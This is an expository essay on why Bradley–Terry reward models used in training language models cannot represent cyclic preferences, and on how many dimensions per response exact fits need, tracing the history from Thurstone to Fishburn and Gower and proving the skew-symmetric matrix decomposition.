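# Why Bradley–Terry rewards are transitive, and how many dimensions cyclic preferences need

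## Comparing responses in pairs: probabilities, log-odds and cycles

A pairwise comparison records which of two items won or was preferred, such as two chess players or two chatbot answers. Statisticians have modelled such comparisons since the 1920s, mostly by giving each item a single number for its strength and making the item with the larger number more likely to win. The best known of these models is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is now the usual way to turn people's opinions of a language model's answers into a training signal. But if judges mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of single numbers agrees with all three preferences. Other models can represent this cycle by storing several numbers per item, and we can use linear algebra to work out how many they need.

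### How comparisons train a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. At that point it continues text rather than answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three further steps. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect comparisons between pairs of the model's answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that assigns a single number to a prompt and response. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established this recipe in 2022, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. Developers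 now also use other methods, such as training on problems whose answers a program can check, but comparisons remain the main source of information about qualities that no program can check.

Annotators are asked to compare responses, rather than write ideal answers or give marks out of ten, mostly because comparing is easier. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their statistical survey of the field, that tone, politeness and harmlessness have no single correct answer for an annotator to write down. They give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The training record consists of the prompt, the preferred response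 and the rejected response.

A single comparison gives little information, since the preferred response need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes an early Anthropic project that used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but the researchers reduced the answers to A or B before training the reward model. Judgements also depend on instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Models of comparison data therefore use the probability of a preference instead of a fixed verdict.

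To build a reward model, engineers usually take a trained language model, remove its output layer and attach a small new layer that produces a single number r, the reward. The Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to choices. It sets the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j at σ(r_i − r_j), where σ is the logistic function,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Training adjusts the network so that the choices annotators actually made become as probable as possible. For each comparison the algorithm computes the loss −ln σ(r_w − r_l), with r_w the reward of the preferred response and r_l that of the rejected one, and it lowers the average. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the model puts the probability of the observed choice at 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the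 probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

These formulas depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change their results. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measurement.

Scoring each response with a single number also takes less computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that comparing K responses takes K runs of a reward model, but on the order of K² runs of a network that reads two responses together and predicts the winner. For 100 responses, that means 100 runs against at least 4,950, one for each pair. However, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that training on a scalar reward can express only transitive preferences,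 those without cycles.

### The log-odds matrix

Fix one prompt and n responses to it. Write P_ij for the probability that a judge, drawn at random from some population of judges, prefers response i to response j. If 80 of 100 judges choose i, the natural estimate of P_ij is 0.8. Judges must choose one of the two, so

P_ij + P_ji = 1.

In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) start from the same identity for tennis and e-sports, where P_ij is the probability that player i beats player j. The identity holds by definition for the judges' preferences, but a network trained to predict those preferences may not satisfy it. A network that reads the two responses one after the other can give a different verdict when their order is swapped. Zhang and colleagues report that shuffling the order during training reduces this asymmetry but does not remove it.

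Log-odds are easier to add and subtract than probabilities, because they can take any value, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability that i wins | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.386 |
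| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 0.405 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.386 |
| 94.1% | 16 to 1 | 2.773 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.595 |

The logistic function σ converts log-odds back to probabilities. For example, σ(1.386) is 0.8. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so the theory assumes that every P_ij lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of i against j equal r_i − r_j.

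Collect all the log-odds in a table L with n rows and n columns, where L_ij = ln(P_ij / (1 − P_ij)). This is the log-odds matrix. Because P_ji = 1 − P_ij, swapping i and j turns the fraction upside down, and the logarithm changes sign:

L_ji = ln(P_ji / (1 − P_ji)) = ln((1 − P_ij) / P_ij) = −L_ij.

Mathematicians call a matrix with this property skew-symmetric. A response has an even chance against an identical copy of itself, so the diagonal entries L_ii are zero. The n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal therefore determine the whole table. That is three numbers for three responses and 4,950 for a hundred. We have not yet assumed anything about human psychology, because any set of pairwise probabilities gives a skew-symmetric L. Conversely, any skew-symmetric matrix gives a consistent set of probabilities.

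### Tournaments and cycles

The sign of L_ij shows which of the two responses judges prefer more often, but not how much more often. If L_ij is positive, judges prefer i to j more than half the time, and we say that i beats j. If no pair is split at exactly 50%, the signs give a winner for every pair. Mathematicians call this record of winners a tournament, after the sporting event in which everyone plays everyone else once.

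Three responses make three pairs, so there are eight possible tournaments. Six of them correspond to the six possible rankings of the responses, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. The table shows one ranking and one cycle, which differ in a single result.

| Pair | A ranking | A cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins | A wins |
| B against C | B wins | B wins |
| A against C | A wins | C wins |

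A tournament is transitive if, whenever i beats j and j beats k, i also beats k. A cycle can include more than three responses, for instance A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but checking triples is enough because any tournament with a cycle contains a cycle of three. To see why, let x, y and z be three consecutive members of a longer cycle, so that x beats y and y beats z. If z beats x, these three form a cycle. If x beats z, leaving out y gives a cycle with one fewer member, and repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

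Cycles can arise even when every judge is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank the same responses, from best to worst, as follows: A, B, C for the first; B, C, A for the second; and C, A, B for the third. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which forms a cycle. For a judge drawn at random from this group, each of these preferences has probability 2/3, or log-odds of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Reward models pool the judgements of many people, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the more general point that a single shared reward function cannot always summarise preferences that vary between annotators. Whether real annotators produce many such cycles is an empirical question.

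### Rock-paper-scissors at 80%

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a cycle. In our version, Rock, Paper and Scissors are three responses, and 80% of judges prefer Paper to Rock, Scissors to Paper, and Rock to Scissors in pairwise comparisons. We use 80% because wins are certain in the real game, which would make the log-odds infinite. Each cell below gives the probability that the row beats the column, with the log-odds in brackets.

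| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% (0) | 20% (−1.386) | 80% (+1.386) |
| Paper | 80% (+1.386) | 50% (0) | 20% (−1.386) |
| Scissors | 20% (−1.386) | 80% (+1.386) | 50% (0) |

Every off-diagonal log-odds entry is ±ln 4 ≈ ±1.386. Each of the three responses beats one of the others and loses to the other by the same margin.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In the log-odds table, the three rows add to zero in every column, so the Scissors row is minus the sum of the other two. The Rock row is not a multiple of the Paper row, so the rank is 2.

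For comparison, rewards of 2.773, 1.386 and 0 for A, B and C produce a table that does follow the Bradley–Terry model. Neighbours in the ranking are ln 4 apart.

| Log-odds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.386 | 2.773 |
| B | −1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| C | −2.773 | −1.386 | 0 |

Here the C row equals twice the B row minus the A row, and the rank is again 2. Bradley–Terry matrices have rank 2 for any number of responses, as Lee and Chen note. Row i is r_i times a row of ones, minus the row that lists all the rewards, so every row is a combination of the same two. If all the rewards are equal, the matrix is zero and has rank 0. A cycle of three has the same rank as a ranking of three because every nonzero 3×3 skew-symmetric matrix has rank 2. If one entry is a nonzero number c, the entry across the diagonal is −c, and the two rows that contain them cannot be multiples of each other,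 which rules out rank 1. Rank 3 would need a nonzero determinant. Transposing a matrix does not change its determinant, while reversing the sign of all three rows reverses the determinant's sign. For a skew-symmetric matrix the two operations give the same matrix, so the determinant is zero. Larger skew-symmetric matrices also have even rank, because each of them splits into rotations in two-dimensional planes.

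The rank of the log-odds matrix determines how many numbers are needed to rebuild it. For 100 responses, the matrix has 4,950 free entries, but if its rank is 2, two numbers per response, 200 in all, are enough.

### Two meanings of fit

An exact fit to comparison data reproduces every probability P_ij, and so every entry of L. A direction-only fit needs to reproduce just the signs of L, which show which response in each pair is preferred. For example, replacing every 80% in the rock-paper-scissors table with 60% would shrink the log-odds to ±0.405 but keep their signs, so the new table would be a direction-only fit to the original rather than an exact one.

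Preferences without a cycle can still have probabilities that no rewards fit exactly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a probability of 80%. The rewards 2.773, 1.386 and 0 get all three directions right. But those rewards give A a 94.1% chance of beating C, because the two reward gaps of 1.386 add up to 2.773. Reducing the gap between A and C to 1.386 would make at least one of the other two probabilities wrong, so no choice of rewards fits all three.

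*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking two common measures of reward models, accuracy on unseen comparisons and calibration. Accuracy depends only on the predicted directions, meaning which response in each pair is predicted to win. Calibration also depends on the predicted probabilities. In a well-calibrated model, responses with a predicted 80% chance of winning win about 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' proof that their vector model can represent any skew-symmetric matrix concerns exact fit, not just matching directions.

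A model that matches every pairwise probability also matches every direction, meaning which response in each pair is preferred. Matching the directions therefore never takes more dimensions than matching the probabilities, and it can take far fewer. For example, if a hundred responses are strictly ranked but their pairwise probabilities are irregular, the log-odds matrix can have rank 100, while a Bradley–Terry matrix of rank 2 reproduces every direction.

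A model that ranks responses by one number each cannot fit a cycle, either exactly or in direction only. A model that gives each response a vector can, if the vectors have enough dimensions. An exact fit needs as many dimensions as the rank of L. A direction-only fit needs only as many as the smallest rank of any skew-symmetric matrix with the same signs as L.

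## 1927 to 1959: why one ranked number per response rules out cycles

Reward models derive from work published between 1927 and 1959 in psychology, chess, food tasting and the theory of choice. The models from that work all give each item a number and favour the item with the higher number. This rules out cycles, whatever curve turns the numbers into probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model also imposes the stricter condition that log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons.

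### Four routes to a single strength

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, looked for a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He noted that an observer who compares the same two specimens repeatedly does not always give the same answer. He therefore supposed that each specimen produces a sensation that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell-shaped normal distribution around a typical value S, and that the observer picks the specimen with the stronger sensation. In the simplest of his five cases, all sensations vary independently and by the same amount. If we take their standard deviation as the unit of measurement, the probability of preferring i to j is

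P_ij = Φ((S_i − S_j) / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic. A specimen that wins 80% of the time lies about 1.19 units above its rival. Thurstone did not think he had discovered a physical scale. He called it an artificial construct, spaced so that the sensations would come out normally distributed.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, Zermelo (1929) gave each player a positive strength u, so that the odds of player i beating player j were u_i to u_j. He then looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable (Glickman, 2013, *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*). Reward-model training still uses this method, called maximum likelihood. *Was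 the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* points out that Zermelo did not take the logarithm of strength, which would have turned his ratios into differences on a linear scale. Statisticians overlooked his paper until the mid-1960s, according to David and Edwards (2001) in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*.

By then the model carried the names of Bradley and Terry, who had found it independently. Bradley came to it from taste tests, where people judge more reliably if they try only a few samples at a time. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) retells an example from the 1952 paper, in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge tasted each pair five times. The model gives diet i a positive worth π_i and sets

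P_ij = π_i / (π_i + π_j),

which is Zermelo's formula. Writing r_i for ln π_i turns it into σ(r_i − r_j), the form that reward models use. The first judge chose diet 1 in only one of ten comparisons, while the second chose it in seven of ten. Pooling their votes gave the three diets 8, 12 and 10 wins, so the pooled scores hid two strong and conflicting opinions.

The psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom of 1959 applies to choices among any number of options. It requires that removing some options leaves the odds between the remaining ones unchanged. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that the axiom holds if and only if each option has a positive strength and people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. If A, B and C have strengths of 16, 4 and 1, people choose A 76% of the time and B 19% of the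 time. Without C, A's share rises to 80%, but the odds of A against B are still 4 to 1. For two options, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model. The paper collects more than twenty such derivations of the model, which helps to explain why it is used in so many fields.

### Why the higher number cannot go round in a circle

Suppose each response has a fixed number, and judges favour response i over response j exactly when r_i is greater than r_j. Now suppose there is a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on up to response K, which beats 1. Then

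r_1 > r_2 > r_3 > … > r_K > r_1,

so r_1 would have to be greater than itself. The same contradiction arises for a cycle of any length.

The proof uses nothing about probabilities except which side of 50% they fall on. It therefore applies to Thurstone's model as well as to Bradley and Terry's. It even covers the cases in which Thurstone let some sensations fluctuate more than others. If the standard deviations are s_i and s_j and the fluctuations are independent, the probability becomes

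P_ij = Φ((S_i − S_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²)).

The denominator changes the size of the advantage, but the sign still depends only on which typical value is higher.

### Log-odds that add up

The Bradley–Terry model restricts the probabilities much further. Its log-odds are reward differences, so when we chain two comparisons the middle reward cancels:

L_ij + L_jk = (r_i − r_j) + (r_j − r_k) = r_i − r_k = L_ik.

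Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so if A is a 4-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 4-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 16-to-1 favourite over C. In 1955 the statistician I. J. Good started from this requirement and derived the single score from it.

Hamilton and colleagues also describe a later justification by Thomas Jech. If A and C never meet, we can compare them only through their results against B. We count a win for A if A beats B and B beats C, a win for C if both results go the other way, and no result otherwise. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8 each, A wins with probability 0.64 and C with probability 0.04, so the odds are again 16 to 1 in A's favour. Jech concluded that this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues find that "a little bold", with good reason, since the argument assumes that B is an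 equally fair test of both teams. If A's style is especially effective against B, the indirect comparison will overestimate A's chances against C.

Additivity has an equivalent form in plain probabilities. For responses 1, 2 and 3, the log-odds L_12, L_23 and L_31 add to zero, so the corresponding odds multiply to one. Clearing the fractions gives

P_12 P_23 P_31 = P_21 P_32 P_13,

which Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes called the product rule. Each side is the chance that three independent comparisons, one per pair, come out as a cycle in a particular direction. So the Bradley–Terry model does allow individual votes to form cycles. It only requires that both directions be equally likely. With the rewards 2.773, 1.386 and 0 from the earlier ranking example, each direction has a probability of 3.8%. In rock-paper-scissors at 80%, the usual cycle has a probability of 51.2% and the reverse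 cycle 0.8%, a ratio of 64 to 1.

Bradley–Terry also implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if P_ij and P_jk are both at least one half, then P_ik is at least as large as the larger of the two. When both are at least one half, L_ij and L_jk are nonnegative, so their sum L_ik is at least as large as either of them. The same argument works for any model of the form F(r_i − r_j) with F increasing, because the gap between i and k is the sum of two nonnegative gaps.

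A model can rule out cycles without satisfying strong stochastic transitivity. In Thurstone's version with unequal fluctuations, suppose A, B and C have typical values of 2, 1 and 0, and their sensations have standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. A then beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. C has the lowest typical value, but its larger fluctuations give it a better chance against A than B has. Strong stochastic transitivity does not guarantee additivity either. The earlier ranking, where the higher-ranked response wins 80% of the time in every pair, satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but no rewards fit it exactly.

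### Checking a table triangle by triangle

We can also reason in the other direction, from a table of log-odds to the rewards behind it. When every pair has a known probability, the table comes from some set of Bradley–Terry rewards if and only if the log-odds add to zero around every triangle. We have already seen that rewards make these sums zero. For the converse, Georgakopoulos and Tyros (2016), in *The Bradley-Terry condition is L_1-testable*, give a short proof. Translated from odds into log-odds, it runs as follows. Pick any response as a reference, call it 0, and give it a reward of zero. Give every other response i the reward r_i = L_i0, its log-odds against the reference. For any two responses i and j, the triangle through the reference gives

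L_ij + L_j0 + L_0i = 0.

Since L_0i = −L_i0, this rearranges to L_ij = L_i0 − L_j0 = r_i − r_j, as the model requires.

The proof uses only triangles that contain the reference. A hundred responses form 161,700 triangles, but checking the 4,851 that contain one chosen response is enough. Counting unknowns gives the same number. The table has 4,950 free entries and the model has 99 free rewards, since one of the hundred is fixed at zero, and 4,950 − 99 = 4,851.

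In practice, many pairs of responses are never compared. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states the criterion for this case. The comparisons form a graph, with a line between every two responses that someone has compared. If the graph connects all the responses, rewards that reproduce the log-odds exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop. The rewards are then unique up to adding the same constant to all of them. Adding up the log-odds along any path from the reference to response i gives the reward for i. Two different paths to i form a loop, so they give the same reward when the sum around that loop is zero.

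Checking triangles is no longer enough here. If judges compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, there are no triangles, but the loop of four can still have a nonzero sum. If the comparisons form no loops, rewards always fit. Many preference datasets contain just one pair of responses for each prompt, so we can't tell from such data alone whether a single reward per response is adequate.

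Bradley's statistical test of the model has one degree of freedom for each of the same conditions. With t items and every pair compared, there are (t − 1)(t − 2)/2 of them, the number of triangles through one item. He applied the test to 372 comparisons of four variants of a food product. One pair was never compared, which left two independent loops and so two degrees of freedom. The test statistic was 2.02, about what chance alone would produce, so he saw no reason to doubt the model for those data.

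Georgakopoulos and Tyros show that a small random sample of triangles is enough to test whether a large table of exactly known probabilities fits the model. If fitting the model would require changing the table by an average of at least one percentage point per pair, checking 110 random triangles detects the misfit with a probability of at least two thirds, however many responses the table contains. The test never rejects a table that fits. Estimated probabilities need more care, because sampling noise alone makes almost every triangle slightly unbalanced.

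The sum can be nonzero even when the preferences contain no cycle. In Xing's model, annotators share one underlying reward but notice some differences more readily than others, so each reward gap is multiplied by an attention factor that depends on the pair. Suppose the underlying rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the attention factor is 1 for A against B and B against C, but 0.5 for A against C. The observed log-odds of A over B, B over C and A over C are then all 1, so the sum around the triangle is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A beats B and C, and B beats C, in line with the underlying rewards, but no Bradley–Terry rewards reproduce the probabilities.

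### One angle per response

It is tempting to conclude that a single number per response holds too little information for a cycle. In fact the restriction lies in the rule that the higher number wins. To see this, give each response one number t_i, but read it as an angle, and set

L_ij = c · sin(t_j − t_i)

for some positive constant c. Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the sine, so the table is skew-symmetric and gives consistent probabilities. Response i now beats every response that lies less than 180 degrees anticlockwise of it.

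If Rock is at 0 degrees, Scissors at 120 and Paper at 240, each beats the one 120 degrees anticlockwise from it, so Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.866, so setting c = 1.601 gives every winner log-odds of 1.386, or an 80% chance of winning. The angles reproduce the whole table with one number per response, but they don't rank the responses, because the larger angle wins when Paper meets Rock and loses in the other two pairs.

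The formula is a special case of a disc game, a term used by Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* and by earlier researchers. In a disc game, each player has two coordinates, and players spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle. If the coordinates are the cosine and sine of an angle, the plane score cos t_i · sin t_j − sin t_i · cos t_j equals sin(t_j − t_i), so we can describe the same model with one angle or two coordinates.

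With no limit on the comparison rule, one number per response can represent any table. We can number the responses from 1 to n and let the rule look up the entry L_ij. This is useless as a model, because the rule holds all the information, but it shows that the count of numbers per response means little until we fix how the model compares them.

The numbers must also stay the same from one comparison to the next. Suppose each response draws a new score every time, and the higher score wins. Let A draw 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B draw 1, 6 or 8, and C draw 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. In Thurstone's model, sensations also fluctuate, but his assumption that they follow normal distributions prevents this kind of cycle.

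### Fitting rewards to rock-paper-scissors

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model produces rewards even when no rewards can match the data. If three responses form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each beats the next 80% of the time, and each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

To prove it, let d be the reward of the majority's choice in a pair minus the reward of the other response. The three values of d, one for each pair, add to zero around the cycle, so their average is zero. When 80% of votes favour the majority's choice, the average loss on a pair is

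0.8 · (−ln σ(d)) + 0.2 · (−ln σ(−d)) = ln(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.2d.

This curve bends upward everywhere, so its average height at three points is at least its height at their average position, with equality only if the three points coincide. The average position is d = 0, where the loss is ln 2, or 0.693, so any unequal rewards give a higher average loss. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for Rock, Scissors and Paper correctly predict two of the majorities, each with probability 73%, but they give Paper only a 12% chance against Rock, and the average loss rises to 0.918.

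A model that predicted 80% for each majority would have a loss of 0.500. No model can have a lower average loss, because individual judges still disagree. The table compares the two losses for cycles of different strengths. The first row is the case of three annotators with rotated rankings. Georgakopoulos and Tyros use the last row as their example of data that the Bradley–Terry model cannot approximate well.

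| Majority in each pair | Sum of log-odds around the cycle | Best Bradley–Terry loss | Attainable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 2.079 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| 80% | 4.159 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 6.592 | 0.693 | 0.325 |

The fit is the same in every row because, given how often each pair was compared, a Bradley–Terry fit depends only on each response's total wins. In a balanced cycle, every response wins half its comparisons. Reversing all three majorities would leave those totals unchanged, so the fitted rewards don't show the cycle or its direction. The standard algorithm converges on cyclic data too, so convergence doesn't rule out a cycle. When the data combine cycles with a ranking, the fit generally returns unequal rewards.

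Accuracy can make a reward model look slightly better than log loss does. A strict ranking of Rock, Scissors and Paper can get two of the three majorities right, so it predicts 60% of individual votes correctly, compared with 80% for a model that represents the cycle. Rewards that differ only slightly reach this 60% with a log loss barely above 0.693. An engineer who looked only at accuracy might therefore conclude that the reward model works somewhat better than chance, even though its probabilities are almost uninformative.

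### Larger networks, other curves and combined scores

A reward model may compute thousands of numbers about a response, but its final layer reduces them to one. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) separate two sources of loss. In their example, three responses form a cycle with majorities of two thirds, and two yes-or-no features together distinguish them. A network that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish response 1 from response 3, so it must predict 50% for that pair when the true probability is one third. A network that uses both features can distinguish all three, but its reward differences still add to zero around the cycle, while the true log-odds add to 3 ln 2.

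Dong and his co-authors prove that the loss above the attainable minimum always splits into these two parts, one from responses the network cannot tell apart and one from preferences no reward can fit. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, representations of intermediate size often had the lowest total. But a network can always leave extra features unused, so with unlimited data and perfect training, adding features cannot raise the best total. The second part, which a larger network cannot remove, may grow, but the first must then shrink by at least as much. When an intermediate size does best, something else must therefore be involved, such as limited data or imperfect training.

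More data does not remove the gap between 0.693 and 0.500 either, because the gap is not a sampling error. Additional votes would make the 80% estimates more precise, and the fitted rewards would converge to equality.

Replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's normal curve gives the same result on rock-paper-scissors, because the corresponding loss also bends upward and equals 0.693 when the rewards are equal. The two curves rarely differ much. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the logistic curve predicts 94.1% for A against C and the normal curve predicts 95.4%. Bradley cites a study of typewriter carbon papers in which both models gave very similar results. Lee and Chen note that every model that applies a symmetric, increasing curve to a difference in scores assumes an underlying ranking. A curve that stays near 50% for small gaps and then rises steeply can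 reduce the loss a little by predicting near-ties for two of the pairs and the correct winner for the third. But no increasing curve can bring the average loss below 0.629 or reproduce all three majorities.

Developers sometimes score responses on several criteria, such as helpfulness, safety and brevity, and add the scores with fixed weights. The weighted sum is still one number per response, so the proof applies if the higher sum wins. The proof also covers any other formula that combines a response's own scores before the comparison, as well as the average reward from several reward models. The weights can vary with the prompt, since the proof concerns responses to one prompt at a time, but they must not depend on which two responses are being compared.

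Combining the criteria after the comparison is different. Suppose three criteria give these scores.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Adding the scores gives a three-way tie, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts 50% for every pair. Suppose instead that each judge picks one criterion at random and compares the responses on that criterion alone, with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Georgakopoulos and Tyros propose a model of this kind, in which players meet in one of several games chosen at random. A beats B with probability 88% on the first and third criteria and 2% on the second, which averages to 59%. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A at 59%, so the averaged probabilities form a cycle even though each criterion on its own ranks the responses.

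## 1961 to 1982: splitting a skew-symmetric matrix into planes of rotation

If the log-odds around even one triangle in a table do not add to zero, no Bradley–Terry rewards fit the table exactly. An exact fit still exists if each response has enough coordinates, and the minimum number is the rank of the table. This follows from a classical linear algebra theorem that every skew-symmetric matrix splits into separate planes and turns the vectors in each plane by 90 degrees. Decision theorists began to describe cyclic preferences with skew-symmetric functions in 1961, and the statistician John Gower used the theorem to plot asymmetric data in 1977.

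### A utility for each pair of options

In 1961 the French mathematician Germain Kreweras published a paper on rationalising intransitive preferences. In ordinary utility theory, each option x has a number u(x). Kreweras instead gave each pair of options a number φ(x, y), which is positive if a person prefers x to y and changes sign when x and y are swapped. The American decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who credits Kreweras with the first description of this approach, worked out axioms, or conditions on a person's preferences, that guarantee a suitable φ. He published *An axiomatic characterization of skew-symmetric bilinear functionals, with applications to utility theory* in 1981 and *Nontransitive measurable utility* in 1982.

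The theory also covers lotteries, which pick an option at random with known probabilities. To compare lotteries p and q, we draw one option from each independently and average φ over the possible pairs:

φ(p, q) = Σ p_x q_y φ(x, y).

This expression is linear in each lottery separately, so Fishburn called the theory skew-symmetric bilinear utility, or SSB utility. If φ(x, y) equals u(x) − u(y), the formula compares expected utilities, as in the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. According to *SSB utility theory* (1984), the general version keeps much of the standard theory's structure but drops its transitivity and independence axioms.

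Independence requires that if you prefer p to q, you also prefer a coin toss between p and r to a coin toss between q and r. Rock-paper-scissors violates this when p is Rock, q is Scissors and r is Paper. Rock beats Scissors, but a coin toss between Rock and Paper is more likely to lose than win against a coin toss between Scissors and Paper. Of the four equally likely pairings, the Rock-or-Paper side wins one (Rock against Scissors), loses two (Rock against Paper, and Paper against Scissors) and ties one (Paper against Paper).

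When preferences are not transitive, every option may lose to some other option. Even then, the minimax theorem guarantees an unbeaten lottery for any skew-symmetric φ on a finite set of options. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give an example in which 100 delegates rank four budget proposals. 70 delegates prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C, and 55 prefer C to A. Proposal D loses to A and to C by 90 votes to 10 but beats B by 55 to 45, so every proposal loses to some other. Brandl and Brandt take φ to be the majority margin, which is 40 for A over B and 10 for both B over C and C over A. A lottery that picks A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 2/3 then ties with A, B and C and beats D by an expected margin of 65.

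### Asymmetry as area

Gower, who worked at Rothamsted Experimental Station in England, came to skew-symmetric matrices from a different problem. Statisticians often draw a table of similarities as a map, with similar items close together. But distance on a map is the same in both directions, while the values in many tables depend on direction. One of Gower's examples was flight times between cities with a prevailing wind. Such a table splits into a symmetric part, the average of the two directions, and a skew-symmetric part, half their difference. The symmetric part can still be drawn as a map. For the skew-symmetric part, Gower applied the decomposition into planes, plotted each item as a point and read the asymmetry between two items from the area of a triangle. The statistics package Genstat still includes his 1977 analysis as a standard procedure.

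A log-odds matrix is skew-symmetric to begin with, so the decomposition applies to all of it.

### Proof of the decomposition

Let L be a skew-symmetric matrix with n rows, and let x and y be lists of n real numbers. Transposing the single number xᵀLy does not change it, but Lᵀ = −L, so

xᵀLy = −yᵀLx.

If we set y equal to x, this gives xᵀLx = 0. In other words, Lx is always perpendicular to x.

Every square matrix has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector z that the matrix scales by a number μ, called its eigenvalue. Both may be complex, so we write z = x + iy, where x and y are real and i is the square root of −1. (As a subscript, i still labels a response.) Multiplying both sides of Lz = μz on the left by (x − iy)ᵀ turns the right-hand side into μ(|x|² + |y|²). The left-hand side becomes 2i xᵀLy, because xᵀLx and yᵀLy vanish and the other two terms combine. Since xᵀLy is real, μ must be i times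 a real number, so it is zero or ±iλ with λ positive. Taking complex conjugates of Lz = μz shows that x − iy is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −μ, so the nonzero eigenvalues come in pairs, iλ and −iλ.

Now take an eigenvector with eigenvalue iλ. The real and imaginary parts of L(x + iy) = iλ(x + iy) are

Lx = −λy and Ly = λx.

Because Lx is perpendicular to x, so is y. The two vectors also have equal lengths, since λ|x|² = xᵀLy = −yᵀLx = λ|y|². We can therefore rescale both to length 1. Call the rescaled imaginary part p and the rescaled real part q. Then

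Lp = λq and Lq = −λp.

In the plane that contains p and q, L turns every vector by 90 degrees and multiplies its length by λ.

It remains to deal with the other directions. If v is perpendicular to both p and q, then

(Lv)·p = −v·(Lp) = −λ v·q = 0,

and the same calculation with q gives (Lv)·q = 0. So L sends vectors perpendicular to the plane to other vectors perpendicular to the plane, and we can repeat the whole argument in the remaining n − 2 dimensions. If the eigenvalue we find is zero, L sends some real vector to zero. We set aside that one direction instead of a plane and carry on. After at most n steps we have some number k of mutually perpendicular planes, and perhaps some leftover directions that L sends to zero. Therefore

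L = λ_1(q_1 p_1ᵀ − p_1 q_1ᵀ) + … + λ_k(q_k p_kᵀ − p_k q_kᵀ).

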